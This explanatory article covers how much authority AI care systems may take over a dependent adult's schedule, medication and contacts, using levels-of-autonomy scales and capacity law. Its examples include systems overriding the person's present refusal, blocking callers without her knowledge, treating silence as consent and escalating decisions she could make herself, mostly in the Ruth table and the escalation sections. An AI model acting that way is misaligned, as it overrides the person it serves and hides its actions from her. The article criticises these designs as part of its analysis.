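# Graded authority for AI systems that manage a dependent person's schedule, medication and contacts

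## Who the systems serve and what they decide

In care technology, graded authority means deciding in advance how much an AI system may do on its own when it manages part of a dependent adult's day. The same software might log that a tablet is still in its box, remind the person to take it, or ring their daughter without asking first. The people these systems serve rely on others for some of their daily routine because of dementia, disability or illness. The systems mostly manage schedules, medication and contacts.

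### The people and the machines

Memory loss accounts for much of the need. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) report in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* that about 20% of Americans aged 65 and over have memory problems. That figure includes mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond ordinary ageing but short of dementia. People with mild cognitive impairment tend to have trouble with phone calls, driving, bills and appointments, and about a third develop dementia within five years. Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Care* that adding a single event to a digital calendar takes several steps, so a calendar may not help much. They also report that at least a quarter of older adults with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia live alone, often with an adult child coordinating their days from a distance.

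Some people become dependent before old age. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brian Marquis, who is 59, has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Several times a day, a robot from a university laboratory rolls into his living room and prompts him to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. His wife, who also has disabilities, wrote to the laboratory after the couple could not find enough home care. Unpaid family caregivers like her are common. About one in four American adults cares for a loved one, according to Spruill's *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (2026).

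The systems come in four main kinds. Companion robots chat with the person and give reminders. One is ElliQ, a tabletop device for which the University of Texas Medical Branch is recruiting older adults to a study (UTMB, 2026). Another is Hyodol, a talking doll that reminds its owner about meals and medication; its maker counts around 14,500 in use in South Korea (Geo News, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, 2026). Care-coordination assistants, such as the research prototype AI-Care, manage calendars and to-do lists through ordinary conversation. Automatic pill dispensers hold sorted doses, release each one at its scheduled time and can send an alert if a dose stays in the tray. Call screeners check incoming calls before the phone rings, then put them through, take a message or block them.

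### Ruth

Ruth, an invented person, is the example throughout. She is 81, has early Alzheimer's disease and lives alone, and her son lives in another city. Real households look much like this. Badeaux, writing for the University of California, Davis, describes Janet Dibkey, who at 82 was living alone with early memory loss while her granddaughter, a neuropsychologist, worried about her from 400 miles away. The granddaughter later designed I-Care, the platform on which AI-Care runs.

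Ruth's system combines a pill dispenser, a call screener and a voice assistant that keeps her calendar. Her son chose it and entered most of the settings. The system has to make three decisions in one week.

On Tuesday a minibus is due to take Ruth to a day centre for older people, and she says she isn't going. The system could cancel the minibus, ask her again in half an hour, tell her son, or do nothing and let the driver ring the bell. On Wednesday a tablet is still in the dispenser an hour after she should have taken it. All week a new acquaintance has been calling her, sometimes twice a day.

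Each of these events has more than one possible explanation. Ruth may dislike the day centre, or she may have slept badly. She may have forgotten the tablet, or left it because it makes her dizzy. The caller could be a friend from church or someone after her savings. What the system should do depends on which explanation is true and on whether the decision is the system's to make.

### Ability is not authority

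Ruth's system could act alone in every one of these cases, since software can cancel a minibus and easily block a phone number. But this technical ability does not give the system authority, which is permission to decide or act that somebody has to grant.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, build a governance scheme on this difference in *Separating Capability from Permission*. The scheme covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and take actions towards a goal. It rates each agent once for what it can do and once for what it may do. The first rating limits how high the second can go, and within that limit the second depends on a judgment about risk, reversibility and who answers for the result. They compare this to an employee who is fully able to do a job but may still need a signature first. A simple device can also be allowed to act alone within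 narrow limits, as a timer does when it unlocks Ruth's eight o'clock compartment every morning. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly treat autonomy as a choice by the developer that does not follow from capability.

Improving the models will therefore not settle how much authority they should have. A more capable system might correctly infer why Ruth wants to stay at home, but it would still need permission to send the minibus away or tell her son.

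The ExxonMobil scheme applies only partly to Ruth's flat. It limits an agent's freedom to the accountability that "the human organization is prepared to accept", which makes sense where one company grants the permission and answers for the damage. Ruth's home has no such organization. Her son can change the settings, but any harm from taking or missing a tablet falls on Ruth.

### The law's words for who decides

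Permission to run part of another adult's life is partly a legal matter, and the law distinguishes legal capacity from decision-making capacity. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to have one's decisions recognised by law, for instance when signing a lease or refusing a treatment. Decision-making capacity, which many texts call mental capacity, is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Ruth may be able to decide about the day centre on Tuesday morning but unable that evening to follow the terms of an investment that a caller describes. Her diagnosis doesn't determine whether she can make either decision. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) applies this principle to software, which should tie capacity and authority to one decision at one time and not infer them from the word "dementia" in a record.

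The distinction between legal capacity and decision-making capacity is safe to use, but what should follow when a person lacks decision-making capacity is disputed. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), interprets the UN disability convention to mean that everyone has legal capacity and that poor decision-making skills never justify taking it away. Yet in most of the national reports the Committee had examined, a person could lose the legal power to decide because of a diagnosis, a choice that others thought harmful, or a failed test of understanding. Such tests remain part of the law in many countries, and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *The Universal Right to Legal Capacity*, calls the right to legal capacity the most contested part of the convention.

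The people around Ruth may act as supporters or representatives. A supporter, whom she has chosen, helps her with decisions but has no power to make them. For example, a supporter might read the day centre's letter aloud and talk it over with her. A representative has the legal power to decide for her. Ruth can appoint one by signing a power of attorney while she is able to (the "attorney" need not be a lawyer), or a court can appoint one. Many countries call the court's appointee a guardian, while England and Wales use "deputy". Who chooses matters because a court can impose a guardian on someone who objects, which is one of the features of guardianship that the UN Committee wants abolished.

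Ruth's son becomes her supporter only if she picks him, and her representative only if a document or a court makes him one. Some laws let close relatives consent to medical treatment for an adult who cannot, but this doesn't give them general authority to decide who may call her. Even a supporter she has picked can put too much pressure on her. The UN Committee identifies undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the supporter and the person supported. It says that protection against undue influence must leave the person free to take risks and make mistakes.

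### Where the usual picture of a user fails

Most writing about AI assistants describes a simpler arrangement. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and carries out actions on behalf of a user, in line with that user's expectations. Usually the same person gives the instruction, benefits from the result, and notices and complains if it is wrong, for example if they asked for a flight to Lisbon and got one to London.

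When a system serves a dependent person, different people may hold these roles. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. By that definition, Ruth's son is the user of the tablet reminder he set up, and Ruth, who hears it every morning, is not. She becomes the user when she asks the assistant to cancel the minibus. The definition works for a research assistant on someone's laptop, but in Ruth's case it leaves open whose interests should count.

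*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this split in the everyday use of health and companionship software built on generative AI by 45 people with cognitive impairment. The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. A man of 60 with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder but couldn't, because the change required a face scan from a second person. A woman of 71 said her son had configured some of her settings and checked what should be on. People with mild impairment tended to put their own judgment and dignity first, while caregivers cared more about controlling risk. The researchers see some use in the face scan because it let people continue an activity that the app treated as unsafe to do alone, but that seems a weak reason to require one for changing the time of a reminder.

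Correcting mistakes is harder still. Ruth will know at once if the minibus turns up on the wrong day, but she may not notice if somebody loads the wrong dose into the dispenser, and if the screener blocks her acquaintance she may never learn of the call. Complaints also become rarer as impairment deepens. Meng and colleagues heard objections to the safeguards from almost everyone with mild impairment, but found few in accounts of severe cases. "She just does whatever she's told," one caregiver said of a woman in the study. She may be content, she may no longer be able to object, or her relatives may now do all the clicking; the researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their interviews. One man with moderate impairment did say that limited information now suited him. But if Ruth stops complaining in a few years' time, that will be poor evidence that the system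 serves her well.

Older adults and caregivers disagree about who should control these systems. Chang and colleagues showed storyboards of imagined home agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs made up of an older adult with memory problems and the relative who cared for them. The healthy older adults wanted to command the agent themselves. Caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened. The older adults with memory problems hoped for an agent that would speak up for them once they no longer could, and one wanted it written into her legal papers. The study was small, and participants were responding to drawings. Those with memory problems also came with their caregivers, which may have softened what they said about their families.

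A healthy woman of 80 in that study trusted an agent to report events plainly, unlike "a son who might be trying to take away your freedom". Her trust makes sense only if the son has not configured the agent, and even then the vendor still controls it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that developers control an assistant's behaviour, memory and intervention thresholds (the points at which it steps in), and can revise them after people have come to rely on it. If an update lowered the threshold from two missed tablets to one, Ruth's son would learn more about her days without either of them having decided that he should. Lange concludes that developers owe users fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that bind anyone with power over another person's interests. This argument supports Ruth well against the vendor but less well against her son, because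 Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

Clinicians, paid carers and public bodies also have a stake in these systems. *Rethinking Health Agents* (2026) starts from the expectation that patients and licensed clinicians keep final authority over care, but leaves open what an agent should do when its suggestion conflicts with a clinician's advice or a caregiver's wishes. In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study with professional caregivers, one participant said that clients sometimes listen to the caregiver better than to their relatives, and another complained of families who see nothing wrong with the care instructions they give. Geo News reports that local authorities supply Hyodol dolls and that welfare workers receive recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain if the user has agreed beforehand. A single agreement is a weak basis for sharing when the person may not remember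 giving it. For this reason, *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026), a review of published research, recommends treating consent as an ongoing process.

### The question

How much may such a system decide, on whose behalf, and when must a human decide instead? Escalation, which means handing a decision or a concern to a named human, has drawbacks, even if it might always seem the safe choice. A man of 67 with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that his software kept sending him to his family over things he could settle himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. Ruth's refusal of the day centre may well be a decision she can make herself.

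The system may also have nobody to ask. Ruth's son could be asleep or in a meeting when the phone rings again, and some people have no such relative. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* notes that care systems commonly assume a relative is always available, which leaves out people who live alone, are on bad terms with their families or have carers who are already exhausted. It warns against filling that gap by letting software make increasingly serious decisions, and proposes that a professional service take over instead.

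## Levels of authority, from recording to acting alone

Engineers have graded the authority of machines since the 1970s, usually on a scale that runs from a human doing everything to a machine doing everything. The steps between mark how much the human still has to decide, approve or hear about. The early scales come from settings very unlike Ruth's flat, and some of their designers' assumptions don't hold there.

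### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, wrote about vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a human operator steers from a distance. Computers could already take over parts of the work, but nobody could yet build a robot to do all of it alone. In a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls that they proposed levels to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. There are ten:

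1. The human makes every decision and hands the job to the computer only to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it.
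7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if it calculates that the human should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human.

The steps between levels are uneven. At level 5 the computer waits for an answer before acting, but at level 6 it goes ahead if none comes. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work, and only what the operator finds out changes. An engineer who can read the log may not mind this, but Ruth is unlikely to ask about a blocked call if she never knew that anyone had rung.

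Sheridan never intended his scale as guidance for design, and in 2000 he noted with concern that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who quotes this remark in a 2020 paper on the STS Roundtable site, objects to placing automation and human control on a single scale, because more of one then always means less of the other. Ruth's dispenser could offer plenty of both by releasing every dose itself while still letting her postpone one by pressing a button.

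### Four functions, graded separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each one a little or a lot.

Managing Ruth's Wednesday tablet involves all four functions. A sensor detects that the tablet is still in the tray. Software compares this with her usual mornings and infers that she has forgotten it. It then selects a response, such as a reminder or a call to her son, and carries it out. Her son might be happy to automate the sensing completely but still want a human to choose the response. Separating the functions also helps to locate mistakes. If Ruth left the tablet because it makes her dizzy, a reminder is the wrong response because the software's analysis was wrong.

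Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation replaces some of what people do and also changes what they do. Once the dispenser reliably reminds Ruth to take her tablets, her son may stop asking about them on the phone, so nobody hears about her dizziness.

Shneiderman accepts that the four functions refine the older scale but thinks they still point towards full automation as the goal. This criticism seems harsh, since Parasuraman and colleagues offer their model for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

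### Five roles for the user

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, distinguishes three kinds of scale for today's AI agents, which grade how well the agent performs a task, the agent's role, or the user's role. The same word can mean opposite things on different scales. On one that grades the agent's role, a "consultant" is an AI that does substantial work when a human calls on it, while Feng and colleagues, who grade the user's role, use the word for a human whom the agent asks for advice.

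They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To illustrate the levels, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and change only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared.

At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research and the agent helps, for example by suggesting search terms or summarising a report when she clicks a button. It may offer to do more, but waits for her approval. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan that she can edit directly, they divide the work, and she can take over the agent's share at any time.

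At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads the work over longer periods and asks for her knowledge and preferences. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over or edit its output herself. At level 4 she is an approver and may choose beforehand which actions need her approval. The agent shows her its plan without asking for comments, and it contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 she is an observer. She can read a log of what the agent does, and her only control is an emergency switch that stops everything.

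The step from consultant to approver is easy to miss. At level 3 the agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while at level 4 it has already picked a format and asks the user to confirm it. For Ruth, the difference is between "What would you like to do on Tuesday?" and "Shall I confirm the day centre?" The second question is easier to answer, which may help her, but it is also easier to answer without thinking. Feng and colleagues worry about this rubber-stamping among ordinary users, and point out that an agent may not recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

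All five versions use the same model, which illustrates the paper's main claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day without supervision. Designers can therefore also limit a system by limiting its tools. For example, a dispenser with no phone connection cannot ring Ruth's son, whatever its settings. Developers can choose autonomy separately from capability, but not every combination is sensible, and an unreliable system still shouldn't act alone on anything that matters.

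*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at each higher level.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which are digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may run, given its technical specifications and the environment it works in. To get one, a developer gives an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit evaluator or a company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body runs private tests before it issues the certificate. The developer has to renew the certificate if the agent gets new tools or moves to a new environment.

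For the tests, they suggest that the agent first try a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a tester helps a little more in each round, beginning with simple approvals and rejections, until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This procedure does not fit well with their main claim, because a weak agent that needs help could end up at the same level as a strong one whose developer built it to ask.

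A certificate could still protect Ruth by limiting what a vendor's update may do. But it would not specify who gives approval, and in this framework the user can be another AI agent. A scheduling agent that sought approval from other software would therefore have a user as its approver, even though no human had agreed to anything.

### Which human?

Sheridan and Verplank could write "the human" without saying who, because an undersea vehicle has an operator whose job is to control it. In Ruth's home, "the human" could mean Ruth or her son. If the system asks for approval before it blocks the new acquaintance's number, it is operating at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, whichever of them it asks. When Ruth approves the block, she decides whom to talk to, and the software saves her from hunting for the setting. If her son approves it instead, he decides whom she may talk to, and she may never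 find out.

More human involvement wouldn't necessarily help Ruth either. A system that consulted her son about every call would have very little autonomy but would still leave her with no say.

Parents and children often want different things from these systems. For *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree*, Berridge (2019) interviewed 18 older women who received home-delivered meals from Meals on Wheels, and 10 of their adult children. The children liked location tracking, home sensors and web cameras more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers could understand the devices and how important it was to involve them fully in the decision. The sample was small, but the finding is directly relevant to Ruth and her son.

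Some sons and daughters won't want to take over. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of only children caring for parents from afar, found that many would put their parent's wishes first. One participant compared heavy monitoring to a boarding school. Another thought privacy protections were unnecessary between relatives. Ruth can't predict what kind of approver her son will be just because he is her son.

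Commercial incentives favour making the son the approver. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies design and market care products for caregivers more than for the older adults who live with them. Its survey of 825 American adults suggests that people want control for themselves. When asked about technology that might one day be used in their care, 94% rated being able to pause a device for privacy as very or extremely important. Two thirds said the same about having their main support person check whether they had changed their mind. The respondents were unusually well educated, nearly all white and comfortable with computers, and were judging imagined scenarios. Still, about a quarter had a history of memory problems, and the researchers found no significant link between that history and how much people valued control.

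Ruth's approval won't always be enough. She may say yes to a question she hasn't understood, and on some days she may be unable to make certain decisions. Her son can then approve in her place only if his legal role allows it.

### Six levels, an approver and a refusal

Six levels of authority are enough for Ruth's household. At level 0 the system records, at level 1 it reminds or informs her, and at level 2 it proposes an action. At level 3 it acts after approval, at level 4 it acts unless someone stops it, and at level 5 it acts and reports afterwards.

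Level 2 combines Sheridan and Verplank's levels 2 to 4, because Ruth or someone else still has to act on whatever the computer suggests. Their levels 8 to 10 have no counterpart, because a system at those levels may not report its actions, which is unsuitable for someone who may not notice them. Recording has its own level at the bottom because being recorded at home can matter to Ruth even if the recording leads to no action. The numbers don't match those of Feng and colleagues. An agent at their level 4 acts alone on most things and waits for approval on a few, so on Ruth's ladder it would be at level 5 for some actions and level 3 for others.

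Each use of a level needs two further entries. The first is the approver, whoever must agree to that use. At level 3 the approver agrees to each action beforehand, at level 4 by not objecting, and at level 5 by giving a standing permission. Levels 0 to 2 also need someone to agree to the recording or the reminders, usually at set-up.

The second entry is whether the action overrides a present refusal, meaning it goes against what Ruth says or shows she wants now. Permission she gave in March doesn't cancel a refusal in June. An override can happen only above level 2, because below that the system takes no action on anyone's behalf. But if it keeps recording after Ruth has told it to stop, it is acting against her and no longer belongs at level 0. Telling other people about her is also an action. Telling Ruth that her tablet is still in the tray is level 1, but telling her son is a disclosure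 and needs its own level.

Ruth's system could use its authority in the following ways, some of which would be bad ideas:

| Level | Schedule | Medication | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: records | Logs that the minibus left without Ruth. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. | Logs when each tablet leaves the tray. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. | Keeps a list of calls and their times. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. |
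| 1: reminds or informs | Tells Ruth that the minibus comes at ten. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. | Tells Ruth that a tablet is still in the tray. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. | Announces who is calling. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. |
| 2: proposes | Suggests a different day at the day centre. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. | Suggests that Ruth ask the pharmacist about her dizziness. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. | Suggests letting an unknown caller leave a message. Approver: Ruth, at set-up. Override: no. |
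| 3: acts after approval | Cancels the minibus when Ruth says yes. Approver: Ruth. Override: no. | Sends the pharmacist a list of missed doses when Ruth says yes. Approver: Ruth. Override: no. | Blocks the new acquaintance when her son says yes, although Ruth wants the calls. Approver: her son, if he has the right. Override: yes. |
| 4: acts unless stopped | Confirms the minibus after Ruth has refused to go, unless her son objects within an hour. Approver: her son, by silence, if he has the right. Override: yes. | Reorders her usual tablets at six o'clock unless Ruth says no. Approver: Ruth, by silence. Override: no. | Sends a withheld number to voicemail unless Ruth picks up. Approver: Ruth, by silence. Override: no. |
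| 5: acts and reports afterwards | Moves the minibus booking when the day centre changes its hours, then tells Ruth. Approver: Ruth, by standing permission. Override: no. | Tells her son about a missed tablet after Ruth has asked it not to, then tells Ruth. Approver: someone with the legal right. Override: yes. | Blocks a number known for fraud, then tells Ruth. Approver: Ruth, by standing permission. Override: no. |

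The two extra entries separate actions that a plain scale would group together. Cancelling the minibus and blocking the acquaintance are both level 3, but only the cancellation carries out Ruth's wishes. Confirming the minibus at level 4 looks the most doubtful, because Ruth has said no and the system treats her son's silence as permission when he may be in a meeting with his phone off.

Even Ruth's own silence is weak evidence that she agrees. She may not have heard the announcement about her tablets, or she may have meant to object and forgotten by six o'clock.

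### Why one level per system is too coarse

Studies of ordinary AI agents suggest that giving the whole system one level, as a vendor might prefer, would fail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and rated them on the five-role scale. Within one product, ordinary chat could run at level 1 and a long research task at levels 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent used the same interface for answering questions and for acting on websites, so users might not expect a request to have real consequences. If Ruth asks "Do I have to go on Tuesday?", she may want reassurance, but the software may treat the question as an instruction to cancel.

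Four of the agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. With tools for building business agents, people configured the agents at levels 1 or 2, with close control over triggers and limits, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 with no human involved. In an office, the same company usually configures the agent and lives with the results. Ruth's son configures her system, but she lives with what it does afterwards, so a single rating could describe his experience of it and be quite wrong about hers.

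Staufer and colleagues also found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four that ran autonomously. Some business platforms offered only the choice of stopping all the agents or withdrawing them from use. If Ruth's system worked that way, she could stop it screening her calls only by giving up her tablet reminders too.

Any single level would be wrong for most of what her system does. If the vendor chose level 5 to let the software block known fraudsters, the software could also tell her son about her tablets without asking her. At level 1, she would have to deal with every fraudulent call herself. Permission therefore has to be set for each action, much as in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, where a fixed check covers the class of action as well as consent and role.

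### Reversibility and intimacy

The usual basis for deciding how much authority to give is risk, which is roughly how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Feng and colleagues recommend their level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. For Ruth, two other properties of an action also matter.

One factor is whether an action can be undone. If the system wrongly cancels the minibus, Ruth loses a morning and can go next week, but nobody can take back a second tablet once she has swallowed it. A blocked number is harder to judge, because unblocking it takes only a moment, but somebody first has to know about the block, and by then the friend from church may have stopped ringing. So how easily an action can be undone in software is a poor guide to whether anyone will undo it in time. Disclosures can't be undone, because her son won't forget what the system has told him.

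The other property is intimacy, meaning how far an action intrudes on Ruth's body, relationships or private time. Older adults in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* didn't want their children to see them undressed or to know "when they are entertaining". They also feared that children who knew too much would bring up moving out. The person watching can also be uncomfortable. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care*, a study of relatives caring for people with mild cognitive impairment, a son who had put a camera in his mother's room said he felt uncomfortable watching her change clothes or rest.

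Comfort also varies with the kind of information. Berridge and colleagues found that 71% of the people they surveyed were at least somewhat comfortable with their main support person tracking their location while they drove, compared with 58% for audio recording at home to detect changes in brain health. People who lived alone, as Ruth does, were less comfortable with both, although this comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups.

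The older engineering scales are worst at capturing intimacy, because the sensors on an undersea vehicle don't expose anyone's private life. A camera in Ruth's bedroom can stay at level 0, never moving a booking or ringing anyone, but it should still need clearer permission from her than a level 5 change to the minibus.

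## Supported decision-making, and whether an AI can be a supporter

Most adults get help from other people and then decide for themselves, and supported decision-making builds on this practice. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, points out that whole professions, such as investment advice and career counselling, exist to provide this help. The law has traditionally authorised someone else to decide for people with cognitive disabilities, as Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell note in *Supported Decision-Making* (2012). Supported decision-making instead offers them help and treats the result as their own decision, even if they couldn't have reached it alone.

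Supported decision-making would begin with Ruth choosing her supporters and the areas of life in which she wants their help. She might ask a friend from church to help with appointments but not with friendships. The friend could find out what the day centre offers, explain it in plain words, talk through the alternatives and, once Ruth has decided, ring the centre for her. The friend passes on Ruth's decision even if it goes against the friend's advice.

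Supporters can have strong opinions. Kohn quotes Elyn Saks, a professor with schizophrenia who makes all her major decisions with the support of family and friends. When a 15-day emergency hospital stay ran out, Saks wanted to fight further commitment in court. Her father, a lawyer, urged her to stay voluntarily, because otherwise she would probably have to report the commitment whenever she applied to practise law. She took his advice seriously and now thinks he was right. She now consults her husband and closest friends but not her parents, because she doesn't want to be the child in the family again. Ruth might leave her son out if she doesn't want him to act as her parent.

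### Article 12 and the call to end substitute decisions

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and it obliges states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Any measure that affects legal capacity must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit the person's circumstances and last for the shortest time possible. An independent authority or a court must review it regularly.

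The demand to abolish guardianship comes from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, not from the text of Article 12, which doesn't mention guardianship. The Committee's 2014 general comment calls on states to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with support. In the Committee's view, a state that introduces support but keeps guardianship alongside it doesn't comply. The Committee also holds that states may not let a substitute consent to medical treatment for a person with a disability, and that the person's right to decide continues during a crisis.

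In January 2018 the UN Committee widened its definition of substitute decision-making with a correction that replaced "and" with "or" in a list of three features, so a regime now needs only one of them to qualify. The features are that the person loses legal capacity, even if only for a single decision; that someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and that the decision-maker acts on the person's supposed best interests. A system of court-appointed guardians who followed people's wishes might have escaped the original definition, but it meets the new one because a court can still appoint the guardian against the person's will.

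The general comment allows for people whose wishes nobody can establish. If significant efforts to find out have failed, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" replaces best interests as the standard. Suppose in a few years Ruth can no longer answer a question about the day centre. The people around her might consider what she used to say about it, and whether she reaches for her coat when the minibus arrives. They should not ask whether the outing would be good for her. But somebody still has to interpret this evidence, and the UN Committee gives no procedure for it, so in practice the standard may come close to substituted judgment.

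### Jack and his friends

Much of the early writing on supported decision-making concerned people with intellectual disabilities, whose abilities tend to stay fairly stable. People with dementia, by contrast, need more help over time. Bioethicists have worked through this problem using the hypothetical case of Jack, an oncologist with mild cognitive impairment whose doctor expects it to become dementia in three to four years. Jack's husband has died, and he has no adult children. He is estranged from his siblings but has many friends he trusts.

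Jack first tells his friends that he wants help planning his estate and moving to a retirement community that also provides care. They then agree that his friends will come to meetings, write summaries and explain the relevant facts again when he has to decide. He would rather have Yolanda's help with money and Michael's with housing. Finally, they put all this into a written agreement, which they revisit with his doctors as his memory gets worse. Explaining the facts again suits his memory loss because he has to remember them only long enough to choose.

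Some bioethicists argue that a person who needs help with decisions may still be able to sign a supported decision-making agreement, because choosing a trusted friend is easier than making the decisions the friend will help with. American law already accepts that people who can't make a medical decision at the end of life may still be able to choose who will make it for them. How much ability the choice requires is still unsettled.

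They oppose abolishing guardianship because someone in a vegetative state cannot make decisions even with support, and Jack himself may eventually need others to decide for him. They think making guardianship the default gives too much weight to protection, while abolishing it gives too little. This dispute doesn't affect most of Ruth's present decisions, because both sides would start by helping her decide. Trends in State Courts' *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship* (2023) similarly suggests that support can delay more restrictive arrangements for older adults with dementia, but perhaps not avoid them for good.

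Jack is also luckier than many people. Whitlatch and Diller (2022) list isolation and a shrinking circle of support among the obstacles for older adults, along with financial exploitation and progressive cognitive decline. Ruth has her son, perhaps a friend or two from church, and the new acquaintance. If she asked the acquaintance to be her supporter, the doctrine would at least start from respect for her choice.

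### How an American agreement works

The United States has not ratified the convention, but many of its states have passed laws on supported decision-making, starting with Texas in 2015. By March 2021 ten states and the District of Columbia recognised formal agreements, and by late 2024 eighteen states and the District had statutes on supported decision-making.

Many of these states provide a form that names the person and the supporters and lists the decisions they may help with, such as money, housing or medical care. It explains that the supporter assists and does not decide, and the person can use it to let the supporter see health or education records. Everyone signs, usually with witnesses. The supporter can then show the form to a bank or clinic. The statutes commonly protect these institutions from liability if they rely on the agreement in good faith, which removes one reason for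 refusing to deal with the person.

Kohn argues that these laws give little to the people they are meant to help. Adults can already ask anyone they like for support without a statute. In most of the states Kohn reviewed, the only new right for the person was that supporters must keep the person's information confidential. Supporters and third parties gained more, and the person could lose something too. In Alaska, for example, ending an agreement requires notice to the supporter and either two witnesses or a notary. Without an agreement, the person could stop asking for help at any time.

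The statutes may still be useful in practice. A doctor who wrongly believes that a patient with dementia can't make decisions may change their mind on seeing a state-recognised form. But the statutes could also lead doctors to listen less to patients with disabilities and expect them to bring a supporter. Kohn reports that a woman with an intellectual disability worried this would happen to her if her state passed such a law.

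### Kohn's objections

Even a well-meaning supporter influences the person's decisions, perhaps without either of them noticing. Kohn explains that the supporter's values affect which facts seem relevant, which options seem realistic, how the supporter analyses them and how the supporter communicates the decision to others. The usual reply is that everyone's decisions depend on other people, so influence alone doesn't make a decision someone else's. Philosophers call this relational autonomy: people exercise their own judgment partly through their relationships, as couples do when they decide things together. This seems right, but it doesn't help anyone distinguish good influence from bad.

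Kohn gives a more troubling example from three of the states reviewed, where a supporter could enforce a person's decision without the person taking part. A supporter might dislike one of the person's friends. If the person says after a quarrel that they never want to see the friend again, the supporter could promptly block the friend's number. Most quarrels pass, but this one may not, because the friend can no longer call to make up. The supporter could also keep raising the subject until the person gives the answer the supporter wants, and then never mention it again.

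Accountability is also weak. North Dakota protects supporters from claims of ordinary negligence, and the statutes Kohn reviewed set no minimum training. Someone who needs help with decisions may not recognise that a supporter is exploiting them, or may depend on the supporter too much to complain. Defenders answer that guardians exploit people too, and that good drafting can reduce the risk. Texas requires supporters to act loyally and avoid conflicts of interest, allows for a temporary replacement if a conflict arises, and requires anyone who knows of the agreement to report suspected abuse. Kohn welcomes the duty of loyalty but points out that compulsory reporting prevents the person from confiding in a doctor or priest on the same terms as everyone else.

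These objections concern the statutes more than the practice. Kohn would prefer laws that stop courts from taking away decisions a person can make with support, and public services that provide this support to people who lack it. These measures would be better for Ruth than a law that gave her son a certificate.

### The evidence on outcomes

There is far less evidence on supported decision-making than the number of statutes might suggest. In 2021 Kohn found only "a handful of pilot studies" on whether support could replace having someone else decide, all from organisations working with people with intellectual disabilities. Preliminary data suggest that people with supported decision-making agreements feel happier and more confident. The Texas court system credits alternatives to guardianship with reducing the number of guardianship applications. That is encouraging, but a fall in applications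 does not show whether people have more control over their decisions.

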